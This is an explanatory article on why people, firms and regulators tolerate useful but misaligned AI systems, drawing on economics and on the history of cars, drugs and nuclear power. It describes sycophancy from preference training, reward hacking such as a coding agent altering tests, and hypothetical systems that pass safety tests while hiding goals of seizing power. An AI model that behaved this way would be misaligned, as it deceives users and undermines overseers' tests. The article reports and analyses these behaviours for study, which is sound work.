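# Public and regulatory tolerance of useful AI systems with flawed values

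## What is a value flaw, and what would it mean to tolerate one?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents to write software, look up medical facts and draft letters. Many of these systems are useful but have goals or dispositions that are partly wrong. For example, a chatbot may praise whatever its user proposes, and a coding agent asked to fix a program may instead change the test that would have exposed the bug. Public and regulatory tolerance of such systems is the willingness of people, companies and governments to keep using, buying or permitting them once they know about the flaw. The extent of this tolerance affects how much market pressure alone will make AI safer and how much will be left to law.

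Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers, its users and the people it affects want it to pursue. A value flaw is a lasting tendency to pursue something else. Residual misalignment consists of the value flaws that remain when a developer releases the system. These definitions don't require a machine to have wishes or feelings. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung says that a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of capturing the queen. Dung measures alignment only against the designers' wishes, which leaves out users and bystanders, but he sensibly treats it as a matter of degree.

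### Errors, misuse and value flaws

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1867 instead of 1869. This is an error, because the chatbot was doing the right thing but did it badly. Another user describes a plan to put all their savings into a friend's untested restaurant, and the chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out. If it generally praises bad plans, it has a value flaw, because its answers depend on what will please the user rather than on the plan's merits. If a fraudster asks for an email that imitates a bank and the chatbot writes it, that is misuse, because the chatbot is carrying out the fraudster's harmful aim.

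Telling an error from a value flaw requires evidence about what the system can do. Dung argues that lack of ability is a poor explanation when the wanted behaviour is easier than what the system already manages, when weaker systems behave better, or when a small change of wording produces the right answer. In the restaurant case, the user can test this by attributing the plan to a stranger. If the chatbot then lists the plan's weaknesses, it was already able to identify them.

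Even a factual error, such as a wrong date, can be a value flaw. In one standard test, a simulated user disputes a model's correct answer with increasing insistence, and researchers count how often the model abandons it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran a version of this test with mathematical and medical questions on three small open models. The finished versions abandoned correct answers at rates between 43% and 68%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors, because the models had just answered correctly.

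The boundary with misuse is less clear. Most developers want their chatbots to turn fraudsters away, so a chatbot disposed to help them departs from what its developer intended. Dung counts it as misalignment that people could coax the early ChatGPT into giving instructions for a Molotov cocktail, since OpenAI, its developer, had tried to train that behaviour out. The fraudster's email is therefore a case of misuse that may also be a symptom of a flaw by the developer's standards.

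### How training leaves a system useful but flawed

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a network to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which gives it fluency and knowledge. Next, in instruction tuning, they train it on examples of good answers to requests. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a separate network (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. For programming and mathematics, an automatic test can supply the score instead.

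The developer wants good answers, but the training signal is only a rating, a predicted rating, or a test result. These scores mostly agree with quality, which is why the method produces useful systems. When they disagree, training reinforces whatever scores well. Raters reward what they believe to be true, as Dung points out, so they reward false statements they believe and penalize true ones they doubt.

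Sycophancy, the best-studied result, is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case warrants. Agreeing with someone who is right is correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses what users assert, or how they see themselves, when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it.

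Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight bias in ratings can grow. In the idealised form of RLHF, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the learned score and $\beta$ sets how hard the developer optimises. Agreement with a user's mistake becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. For illustration, say the earlier model agreed with a mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers carry three times the weight $e^{\beta r}$ of correcting ones. The odds of agreement go from 1:4 to 3:4, so the rate rises to about 43%. Had the earlier model agreed only 1% of the time, the same bias would have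 brought it to about 3%. A model with a firm grip on the facts has little for the bias to work on.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from ever larger batches made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and rarer on the rest.

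Researchers disagree about how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three models after each training stage, using three benchmarks. After instruction tuning, and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, so the pattern may not hold for larger models. It is consistent with the mathematics, which allows preference training to either increase or reduce sycophancy.

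The ratings vary in how much they favour agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from the public on an open website, and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. When a user made an invalid moral claim, the public voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned slightly against it. Developers' later choices add to the problem. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

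The cause of flattery matters for tolerance because it affects how likely the flattery is to last. If customers want flattery, market pressure will keep it in AI systems. If much of it comes from the data and product features that developers choose, as Yang and colleagues suggest, developers could remove a good deal of it without going against what customers want. The evidence so far partly supports both explanations.

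Automatic tests produce a different flaw called reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the task it was meant to measure. In a classic case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for getting closer to the finish. Dung recounts that the agent found a spot where it could collect more points than by racing if it drove in circles, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat. A less capable agent might have missed this strategy and raced as intended. Shapira and colleagues class a biased automatic test as a specification failure, since a correct test would have separated good outcomes from bad ones.

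The circling boat was useless as a racer, and anyone watching could see it. Flattery is harder to spot. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 governance proposal, observes that sycophancy "hides inside helpfulness" because agreeable answers look cooperative and kind, and so pass the usual measures of helpfulness. The proposal treats sycophancy as a product of training that better instructions will not cure. A coding agent that cheats on one task in fifty is somewhere between these two cases. Most of its work is honest, and its owner may not discover the cheating for months.

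### Whose goals, and whose harm

Who objects to a flaw depends a good deal on whom it harms. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are harms a decision causes to people other than those who make it.

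In Korinek and Balwit's first example, a developer, Ted, wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias and leaves race out of the data. The program uses names, addresses and schools as proxies for race, so its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does not do what Ted wants. In their second example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. If Mark were dismayed by the polarisation, the same system with the same effects would also be a failure of direct alignment, because he had specified too narrow a goal.

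A dismayed Mark has his own reasons to repair the system, but if he is indifferent, someone else has to push him to do it. Korinek and Balwit expect social alignment to often be an afterthought. Employees, shareholders and customers can apply some pressure, for instance by refusing to buy. But Korinek and Balwit doubt that informal norms alone can govern corporations, so they look to prohibitions, liability and taxes for the rest. They accept that systems may do some harm. A tool that creates great value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having if society would choose that tradeoff, though people disagree about many such tradeoffs.

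Chatbots complicate the scheme because Korinek and Balwit treat a system's creator, operator and controller as one party. With a chatbot, one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a third party types the questions. Reward hacking in a coding agent cheats the customer who paid for working software, and that customer will complain on finding out. Sycophancy also harms users, but in a way they enjoy. It can harm people outside the conversation too. One benchmark used by Yang and colleagues gives a model each party's account of the same personal quarrel in turn. Sycophantic answers clear whichever party is speaking, and the absent party cannot respond by cancelling an account.

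### What counts as tolerance

To tolerate a flawed system is to keep using, buying or permitting it despite a known flaw, whether or not one approves. Customers show tolerance when they keep paying for a chatbot they know flatters its users. Governments show it when they know of a flaw but let the product stay on sale. People also express tolerance when they tell a pollster what they would put up with. This stated tolerance can differ widely from the tolerance shown by what people use, buy and permit. For example, someone may call flattering chatbots unacceptable in a survey but still use one.

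Under that definition, people can tolerate only a flaw they know about. A user who takes a sycophantic chatbot's praise at face value is deceived, so high usage is weak evidence of tolerance unless we know how many users have noticed the flattery. Continued use also doesn't imply that users are content. They may lack a better product or have come to depend on this one, as some did on OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o model. Legal permission is ambiguous too, because a legislature permits by default any flaw it has not yet considered.

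Safety regulators have faced a similar problem. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". It defines tolerability as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", with confidence that someone is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk keep it under review and reduce it further where they can, whereas they will take an acceptable risk more or less as it stands.

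HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general. HSE treats risks at the top of the scheme as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Risks at the bottom are those that people regard as trivial in daily life. A risk in the wide band between is tolerable if those responsible have assessed it properly, have reduced the risk that remains after safeguards to as low a level as reasonably practicable, and check periodically that this is still so. HSE sets numerical limits for risks of death but warns against reading them rigidly. It still relies on the framework and says its principles have not changed.

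By this standard, a flattering chatbot would be tolerable only if its developer had measured the flattery, reduced it as far as was practicable and kept checking, however many millions of people used it. HSE also distinguishes society's willingness to tolerate a risk from each person's, so a risk can be tolerable overall even if some of the people exposed to it would never have agreed to it. The nuclear document gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living beside it and benefits others further away. HSE observed that people demand much lower levels of risk when they have not chosen it than when they have, and held that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, with experts advising. This is close to the distinction engineers draw between direct and social alignment.

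### Why the answer matters

If customers and regulators reject systems with known value flaws, a developer that ships one loses business, so developers have a commercial incentive to align their systems. Dung supports a similar conclusion, arguing that less aligned systems tend to be less useful, other things being equal, so there is less incentive to deploy them. For example, nobody would want a self-driving car that valued its passengers' safety much less than the passengers do. But Dung also argues that a sufficiently capable system would attract strong commercial and military interest despite its flaws.

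The car example works because the passenger is both the customer and the potential victim. A car that protected its passengers but undervalued pedestrians might sell well until a regulator stepped in. If people accept flawed systems whenever they are useful enough, developers have a commercial incentive to provide only as much alignment as customers demand, and customers can demand it only for flaws they notice and mind. They may not mind flattery because they enjoy it, and they may never see harm to strangers.

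## Why would anyone deploy a system known to have flawed values?

The simplest reason to think nobody would knowingly sell a system with flawed values is that flaws customers notice are bad for business. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Carlsmith argues that if developers couldn't give such robots the right objectives, they would have great trouble making a profitable one, so we shouldn't expect the robots to kill many cats. Failures after release also cost money. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 led to about $20 billion in direct costs, by an estimate Carlsmith cites, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

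A flaw can also reduce sales before it harms anyone. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues, as Dung does, that misaligned systems are less useful. Grace adds that buyers who cannot check a system's values have reason to avoid it even if those values are fine. Grace thinks employers often treat people the same way, preferring staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

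Market prices may restrain a flawed system even when its owner can't. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent gives weight to the firm's profit, but also to a score that the owner doesn't value, such as a test result it gets by reward hacking. It diverts an amount $b$ of its capacity $A$ to the score, choosing $b$ to maximise

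$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b),$$

where $\Pi$ is profit, $f(b)$ is the value of the score to the agent, and $m$ is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep, given some risk of a disaster that hits every firm. When agents divert more, less useful AI work remains, firms want fewer workers to go with it, and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful work more profitable, so further cheating costs the agent more. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values of the model's parameters, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion. That is a rough exercise and measures nothing directly. The restraint also disappears if the agent gives profit no weight.

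Competition gives developers a direct reason to train systems to do the tasks customers set. People can quickly judge whether a program runs or a letter reads well, so developers can collect ratings cheaply and sell the result. Rival products may also offset one another's biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) imagines a doctor who consults models from several drug companies, each biased toward its maker's drug. If every company takes part, the biases cancel out, and the doctor can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This works only when the flaws differ, so consulting several chatbots doesn't help if they all flatter. The experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) showed that training models for market success can also create flaws, and the harm from deceptive sales pitches and disinformation usually falls on the public.

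A broader argument is that voters, boards, journalists and governments, not just customers, will want confidence that a very powerful system is safe, much as they do with a new drug, and that "probably safe" won't satisfy them. A developer that could show its system was aligned would then have a huge advantage, because nobody else could release anything. The early response to Covid-19 gives this view some support, since governments that had done little in February 2020 closed schools and shops within weeks. But developers under this pressure also have a reason to make a system look safe on every available test, and customers and officials may be unable to tell whether it is safe.

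### What usefulness screens out

Carlsmith accepts that a useless robot won't sell, but thinks this rules out only flaws that make a system obviously useless. Even careless developers test a product before release, so they will catch a system that ignores instructions or cheats at every chance. They are much less likely to catch one that behaves well in the laboratory but would behave badly in a situation it hasn't yet encountered. Carlsmith is writing about a tendency to seek power in ways nobody intended, but the reasoning also applies to milder flaws.

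Developers may deploy a system they know is flawed because they expect to gain more than they lose. The system might earn money or help cure diseases for years before anything goes wrong, and they might expect its failures to be rare, small or easy to correct. Developers may also deploy a flawed system because they wrongly believe it is sound. They cannot test it in every situation it will face, and a sufficiently capable system that could pursue its own goals better after release would have a reason to pass the tests.

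Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent, which cheats on one task in fifty, saves its owner $200 per task, and that each cheat costs $2,000 to fix. The cheating costs $40 per task on average, so an owner who knows about it still gains $160 per task and has no financial reason to stop using the agent.

Carlsmith illustrates how hard it can be to forgo a useful system by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and will design vaccines, clean energy technology and political strategies in return for food and entertainment. They don't value being helpful, and would seize power in some circumstances if it got them more food. Everyone is careful at first, but then a pandemic breaks out, and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine quickly. Candidates who refuse to consult them lose elections, and companies that refuse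 fall behind. Carlsmith thinks people would find it harder and harder to hold back, even knowing the risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly predicts that as AI systems prove effective, companies will face more pressure to adopt them, and states and individuals will see more reason to.

### Good enough to sell

In *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger imagines a robot that is aligned well enough to sell but not well enough to be safe. It has learned its users' values well enough to fold towels, a task that is hard to specify by hand, but every second there is a one in 100 million chance that it decides to take over the world. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the robot has a 73% chance of getting through a year of safety tests and looking like a viable product. On average, a single robot would turn dangerous after about three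 years, but if its maker sold a thousand of them, the first would do so after about 28 hours.

Krueger calls this level of value learning "good-enough". Developers will probably reach it before they can make a system safe enough for everyone it might harm, since a product can sell if it works nearly all the time. Until then, progress in alignment can increase the danger. A robot that tore every towel would stay in the laboratory, but a better-aligned one would go into thousands of homes. Krueger acknowledges that the effect might also be good, for example if more researchers worked on teaching machines human values.

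How much this matters depends on how long robots are saleable but not yet safe. That period will be short if the research that makes them saleable soon makes them safe as well. More testing would also help, since running ten of these robots for a year would have about a 96% chance of revealing the flaw. This is more reassuring for a tendency to break plates, which testers can observe and fix, than for a tendency to seize power, because the first attempt they observe may be disastrous.

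### The cheap lawyer and the 1% risk

People may knowingly use a dangerous system. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Grace, describes someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. This client believes that the AI has bad motives and that giving resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and cares about that. But the client still has a reason to choose the AI, because using it for one case saves $9,900 and adds very little to the problem.

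If everyone reasons this way, they can all end up worse off. As an invented example, suppose a million people face the same choice, and each use of the AI lawyer does $15,000 of harm, spread evenly among them. Choosing the AI saves a client $9,900 and exposes them to only a cent and a half of harm from their own decision, so each client gains by choosing it even if everyone else chooses it too. But if they all do, each suffers $15,000 of harm and ends up $5,100 worse off than if they had all paid for human lawyers.

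In the second case, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or try to cancel the project. They believe that models will threaten humanity's existence at some size, and they see a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Cancelling would badly damage their career. They care greatly about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. Even at ten times, a 1% risk of losing that future would count for only a tenth of a career, so they will deploy if cancelling would damage their career by more than that. To sacrifice a whole career to avoid the same risk, someone would have to value humanity's future at a hundred careers or more.

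The choice to deploy is even easier when the expected harm is far off. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who can buy an AI strategist that will decide whether his business thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably wouldn't hesitate, just as businesses run petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be catastrophic in hundreds of years. Bob's supplier hasn't deceived him, and he would prefer a good future for humanity if he didn't have to give anything up for it.

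### How much risk a firm will accept, and how much society should

These choices go wrong because most of the harm falls on other people. The same problem leads companies to take too much risk on a larger scale, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a firm gains $10 billion by deploying a system that might cause $1 trillion of harm. The firm can lose only the $100 billion it has, so it comes out ahead on average, and will deploy the system, as long as the probability of the harm is below 10%.

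Society bears the whole $1 trillion loss. If it gains $50 billion in all, including the firm's share, it breaks even at a risk of 5% (50 divided by 1,000). At a risk of 8%, the firm expects to gain $2 billion after losses, while society expects to lose $30 billion. The firm therefore deploys the system, even though society would be better off if it didn't.

Now suppose society gains $200 billion, because customers get far more from the system than they pay for it. Society's limit rises to 20%, while the firm's stays at 10%. At a risk of 15%, the firm expects to lose $5 billion and doesn't deploy the system, although society would have gained $50 billion on average. Carlsmith suggests that something like this may happen with self-driving cars, which may be too safe by the time most people use them, meaning that they could have replaced human drivers sooner.

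The general rule follows from comparing the two limits. Let $g$ be the firm's gain and $L$ the most it can lose, and let $G$ and $H$ be society's total gain and the total harm. The firm accepts too much risk when

$$\frac{g}{L} > \frac{G}{H}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{g}{G} > \frac{L}{H}.$$

A firm is too willing to deploy when its share of the gain is larger than its share of the harm. The firm in the example bears a tenth of the harm in both versions, but receives a fifth of the gain in the first and a twentieth in the second. The calculation treats a trillion dollars of harm as ten times as bad as a hundred billion. A society that especially wants to avoid catastrophes would set a lower limit.

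More detailed economic models also allow for both too much and too little investment in AI. In Pinter's model of an economy with one sector, owners treat the risk of a common disaster as outside their control, so they can invest too much. The shared risk also weakens the restraint that prices provide, because the disaster becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity, and this reduces the expected reward for honest work but not the reward for cheating. The same economy can therefore settle at a low or high level of cheating. But in an example with two sectors, firms invest too little in the one that makes consumer devices. More AI there would make software relatively scarce and raise its price, which would lead the software firms' agents to do more useful work.

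*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds that fear of security breaches can lead a firm to deploy less AI than it otherwise would. The firm may still deploy more than is best for society, because outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach. A firm's visible caution is therefore weak evidence that it is being cautious enough.

### What changes if a rival would deploy anyway

Suppose the market has room for only one such system, and a rival will release an equally risky one if the firm doesn't. If the firm would lose its $100 billion only when its own system caused the harm, its limit stays at 10%. But the firm may bear some of that loss even if the rival's system causes the harm, through an economic crash or a ban on the whole industry. If that part is $40 billion, only the other $60 billion depends on the firm's choice, so its limit rises to 10 divided by 60, or about 17%.

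At a 12% risk of disaster, a firm that deploys now loses $2 billion on average, which would normally be enough to stop it. But it would lose $4.8 billion if it let its rival go first. The firm therefore deploys, and the rival would do the same in its place, although both would be better off if neither did. If the firm would suffer the whole loss whichever company deployed, no disaster would be large enough to deter it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result for a winner-takes-all race, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

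"Someone else would do it" is a good excuse for deploying a flawed system only if one system would replace the other, since holding back would then protect nobody. If both systems go into use, each adds risk. If two independent systems each have an 8% chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one causes it is about 15%.

The number of developers also matters. Carlsmith expects more of them to become able to build powerful systems over time, and they will differ in how much danger they see and how much they care about it. If ten developers each had an independent 20% chance of deploying a system with flawed values, the chance that at least one would do so would be 89%. Still, Carlsmith warns against reading too much into abstract models. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability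 prevent it.

### When liability, insurance or reputation closes the gap

A court can correct a firm's incentives by making it pay for harm to others. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem with advanced AI, that developers create risks they don't bear. In the invented example where society gains $50 billion, a possible loss of $200 billion would lower the firm's limit to 5%, the same as society's. Without any liability, the firm would have little reason to look for the flaw. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as firms' exposure approaches zero, they will cut spending on checking their agents to the minimum feasible level.

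Liability can also go too far. If the firm had to pay the full trillion, its limit would fall to 1%, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit. Something similar may have happened in the United States by the 1980s. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), liability law created so much uncertainty that makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among many others, could not afford insurance or sometimes could not get it at all. Vaccines protect many people who never pay the manufacturer, so too much caution among vaccine makers could harm the public.

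For the largest harms, though, the usual problem is that the firm cannot pay. The firm in the example has $100 billion, so a judgment for $200 billion would bankrupt it and leave half of it unpaid. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In an essay for Noema, Weil points out that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care if the harm gets worse. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that a legal cap on a developer's liability changes less than it appears to, because a developer already cannot pay more than it has.

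Insurance can help by making the firm pay now for a possible future loss. If the risk of $200 billion in damage is 8%, cover would cost at least $16 billion. That is more than the firm's $10 billion gain, so the firm would have to make the system safer or abandon it. But a firm has no reason to insure itself against damages it could never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore concludes that the law must require such cover.

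Someone must also be able to pay the claims. For American nuclear power, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry covers about $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar structure for AI catastrophes. It reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under insurance policies written for other purposes, whose premiums don't account for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A value flaw in one widely used model could therefore produce claims from many customers at once, whereas insurers prefer risks that affect customers separately.

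Concern for reputation can restrain a company without a court or an insurer, but customers have to notice the harm and know whom to blame. It works well when a robot hurts cats but badly when a chatbot flatters its customers, because they enjoy the flattery. Trout and colleagues add that AI developers share a reputation. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt all of them, which gives each a reason to police the others. It also gives each less reason to hold back alone, since a rival's accident would damage its reputation too.

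### Harm that nobody can undo

Lawsuits, insurance claims and lost orders come after the damage, so they can deter a developer only if it expects courts, customers and its own business to exist afterwards. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, would remove all three. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that even governments are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages) in the face of such risks. Weil reckons in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

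Weil's remedy is to have courts charge developers for near misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system causes a $1 million accident through a flaw that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm instead. The expected cost of the avoided disaster is $100 million, which the court would add as punitive damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that American courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also doubts that courts could reliably identify smaller harms associated with the larger risk, or that developers would learn much from such an indirect signal.

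The remedy also depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely, and Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as systems become more capable. Tan is more hopeful about deterrence, because a developer cannot know whether a misaligned system will cause a moderate disaster or an existential one, so the fear of paying for a moderate disaster should discourage it from risking either. This argument is persuasive when the same flaw could lead to both, but it offers little protection against a flaw that stays hidden until the system is powerful enough to do permanent damage.

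Fear for their own lives might restrain developers even when financial incentives don't. Carlsmith observes that people who release something like a deadly engineered virus endanger themselves and their families, while the harm to someone who burns coal is usually small and distant. But releasing any single AI system may add only slightly to the danger, and people have often risked death for power, glory or a cause.

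None of this would restrain someone in Bob's position, who will be dead long before the harm occurs. Even a company that somehow remained liable for centuries would hardly be deterred. If it discounted future costs at 3% a year, it would value $1 trillion of harm in 200 years at about $2.7 billion today, so it would deploy the system for a gain of $10 billion even if the harm were certain.

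## What harm have societies accepted from other useful technologies?

According to the arguments so far, people will often use a harmful product if it is useful enough, especially when the harm falls on others or comes late. The history of other technologies is a partial check on this prediction. Societies have had to decide what to do about dangerous cars, medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners, and about social media designed to hold users' attention, and they accepted far more harm from some of these than from others.

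| Technology | Main benefit | Harm | What changed the rules | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | Personal travel | About 1.5 million deaths by the end of 1965 | A campaigner's book, then a 1966 safety law | 48 years after deaths first passed 10,000 a year |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Relief from arthritis pain | Roughly 100,000 heart attacks in the US, by one estimate | A clinical trial, after which the maker withdrew the drug | Four years from the first warning sign |
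| Nuclear power | Electricity with little air pollution | Probably thousands of deaths worldwide, mostly from two accidents | Accidents | In Germany, under four months from the Fukushima accident to a vote to close all reactors |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Cheaper flights | 346 deaths | A second crash | Under five months from the first crash |
| Social media | Contact, news and entertainment | Disputed harm to young people's mental health | Age limits and jury verdicts | About two decades, with appeals pending |

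### Cars

Cars killed about 1.5 million Americans before Congress required general safety standards for them, according to yearly figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Manufacturers blamed drivers and bad roads. In November 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of putting style ahead of safety for profit. Ten months later President Johnson signed a law requiring federal safety standards for all new cars. The Senate had passed its version 76–0 and the House 371–0. Given these unanimous votes, the long delay looks more like inattention than a considered judgement that the deaths were worth it.

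US roads had 5.50 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1966. The rate was 1.19 in 2024 and an estimated 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. At the 1966 rate, about 181,000 people would have died over the miles driven in 2024, instead of 39,254.

It is less clear how much of this the law achieved. *Highway Safety 1979*, an official report, credited federal standards and programmes with a 39% fall in the death rate since 1966. But the rate had already fallen by about 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966, compared with 3.8% a year from 1966 to 1979. Part of the later fall came in 1974, when an oil shortage led Congress to lower speed limits. However, the rate had been rising for five years before the law, so the earlier decline might not have continued without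 it.

Congress also had to make manufacturers repair dangerous cars for free. The manufacturers had promised to do this voluntarily but broke the promise in 1971 and 1972, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. Between 1977 and 1980 they recalled more cars than they sold. Americans wanted cars to be safer but never seriously considered giving them up.

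### Prescription drugs

Drug regulators openly accept harm, because almost every effective medicine injures some of the people who take it. They approve a drug when they judge that its benefits outweigh its known risks, and rely on later experience to reveal other risks. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious effects that the original trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026).

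The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is one example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999. A year later the agency received results from a trial in which about 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that people first thought naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not test that idea. Merck added a warning to the label in April 2002 and kept selling the drug. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx raised the risk, and Merck withdrew it.

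Vioxx did a lot of harm in total, but the harm was hard to see in any one patient. Heart attacks are so common that no doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused. The final trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and the FDA told users that the risk to an individual was "very small". But more than 80 million people had taken the drug. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the American toll at about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths, and adds that reports of the main trials left out some heart attacks and deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

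Even after the final trial, Merck's chief executive thought the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label. Merck withdrew the drug partly because patients had alternatives, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. According to *Getting It Right*, expert advisers recommended that two similar drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, stay on sale with strong warnings. The FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, but doctors still prescribe Celebrex. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes after approval.

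### Nuclear power

If people weighed only benefits against deaths, they would accept nuclear power more readily than coal. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Its estimate for nuclear power is 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Even with higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll, nuclear power would still be far safer than coal.

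Yet Germany closed its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident and the last ones in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimate that the closures led power companies to burn more coal and gas, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

Nuclear power struggled because of economics as well as fear. American utilities were cancelling reactors even before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Countries also differ in their acceptance of nuclear power. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and Belgium abandoned its planned phase-out in 2025.

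### Why some risks are harder to accept

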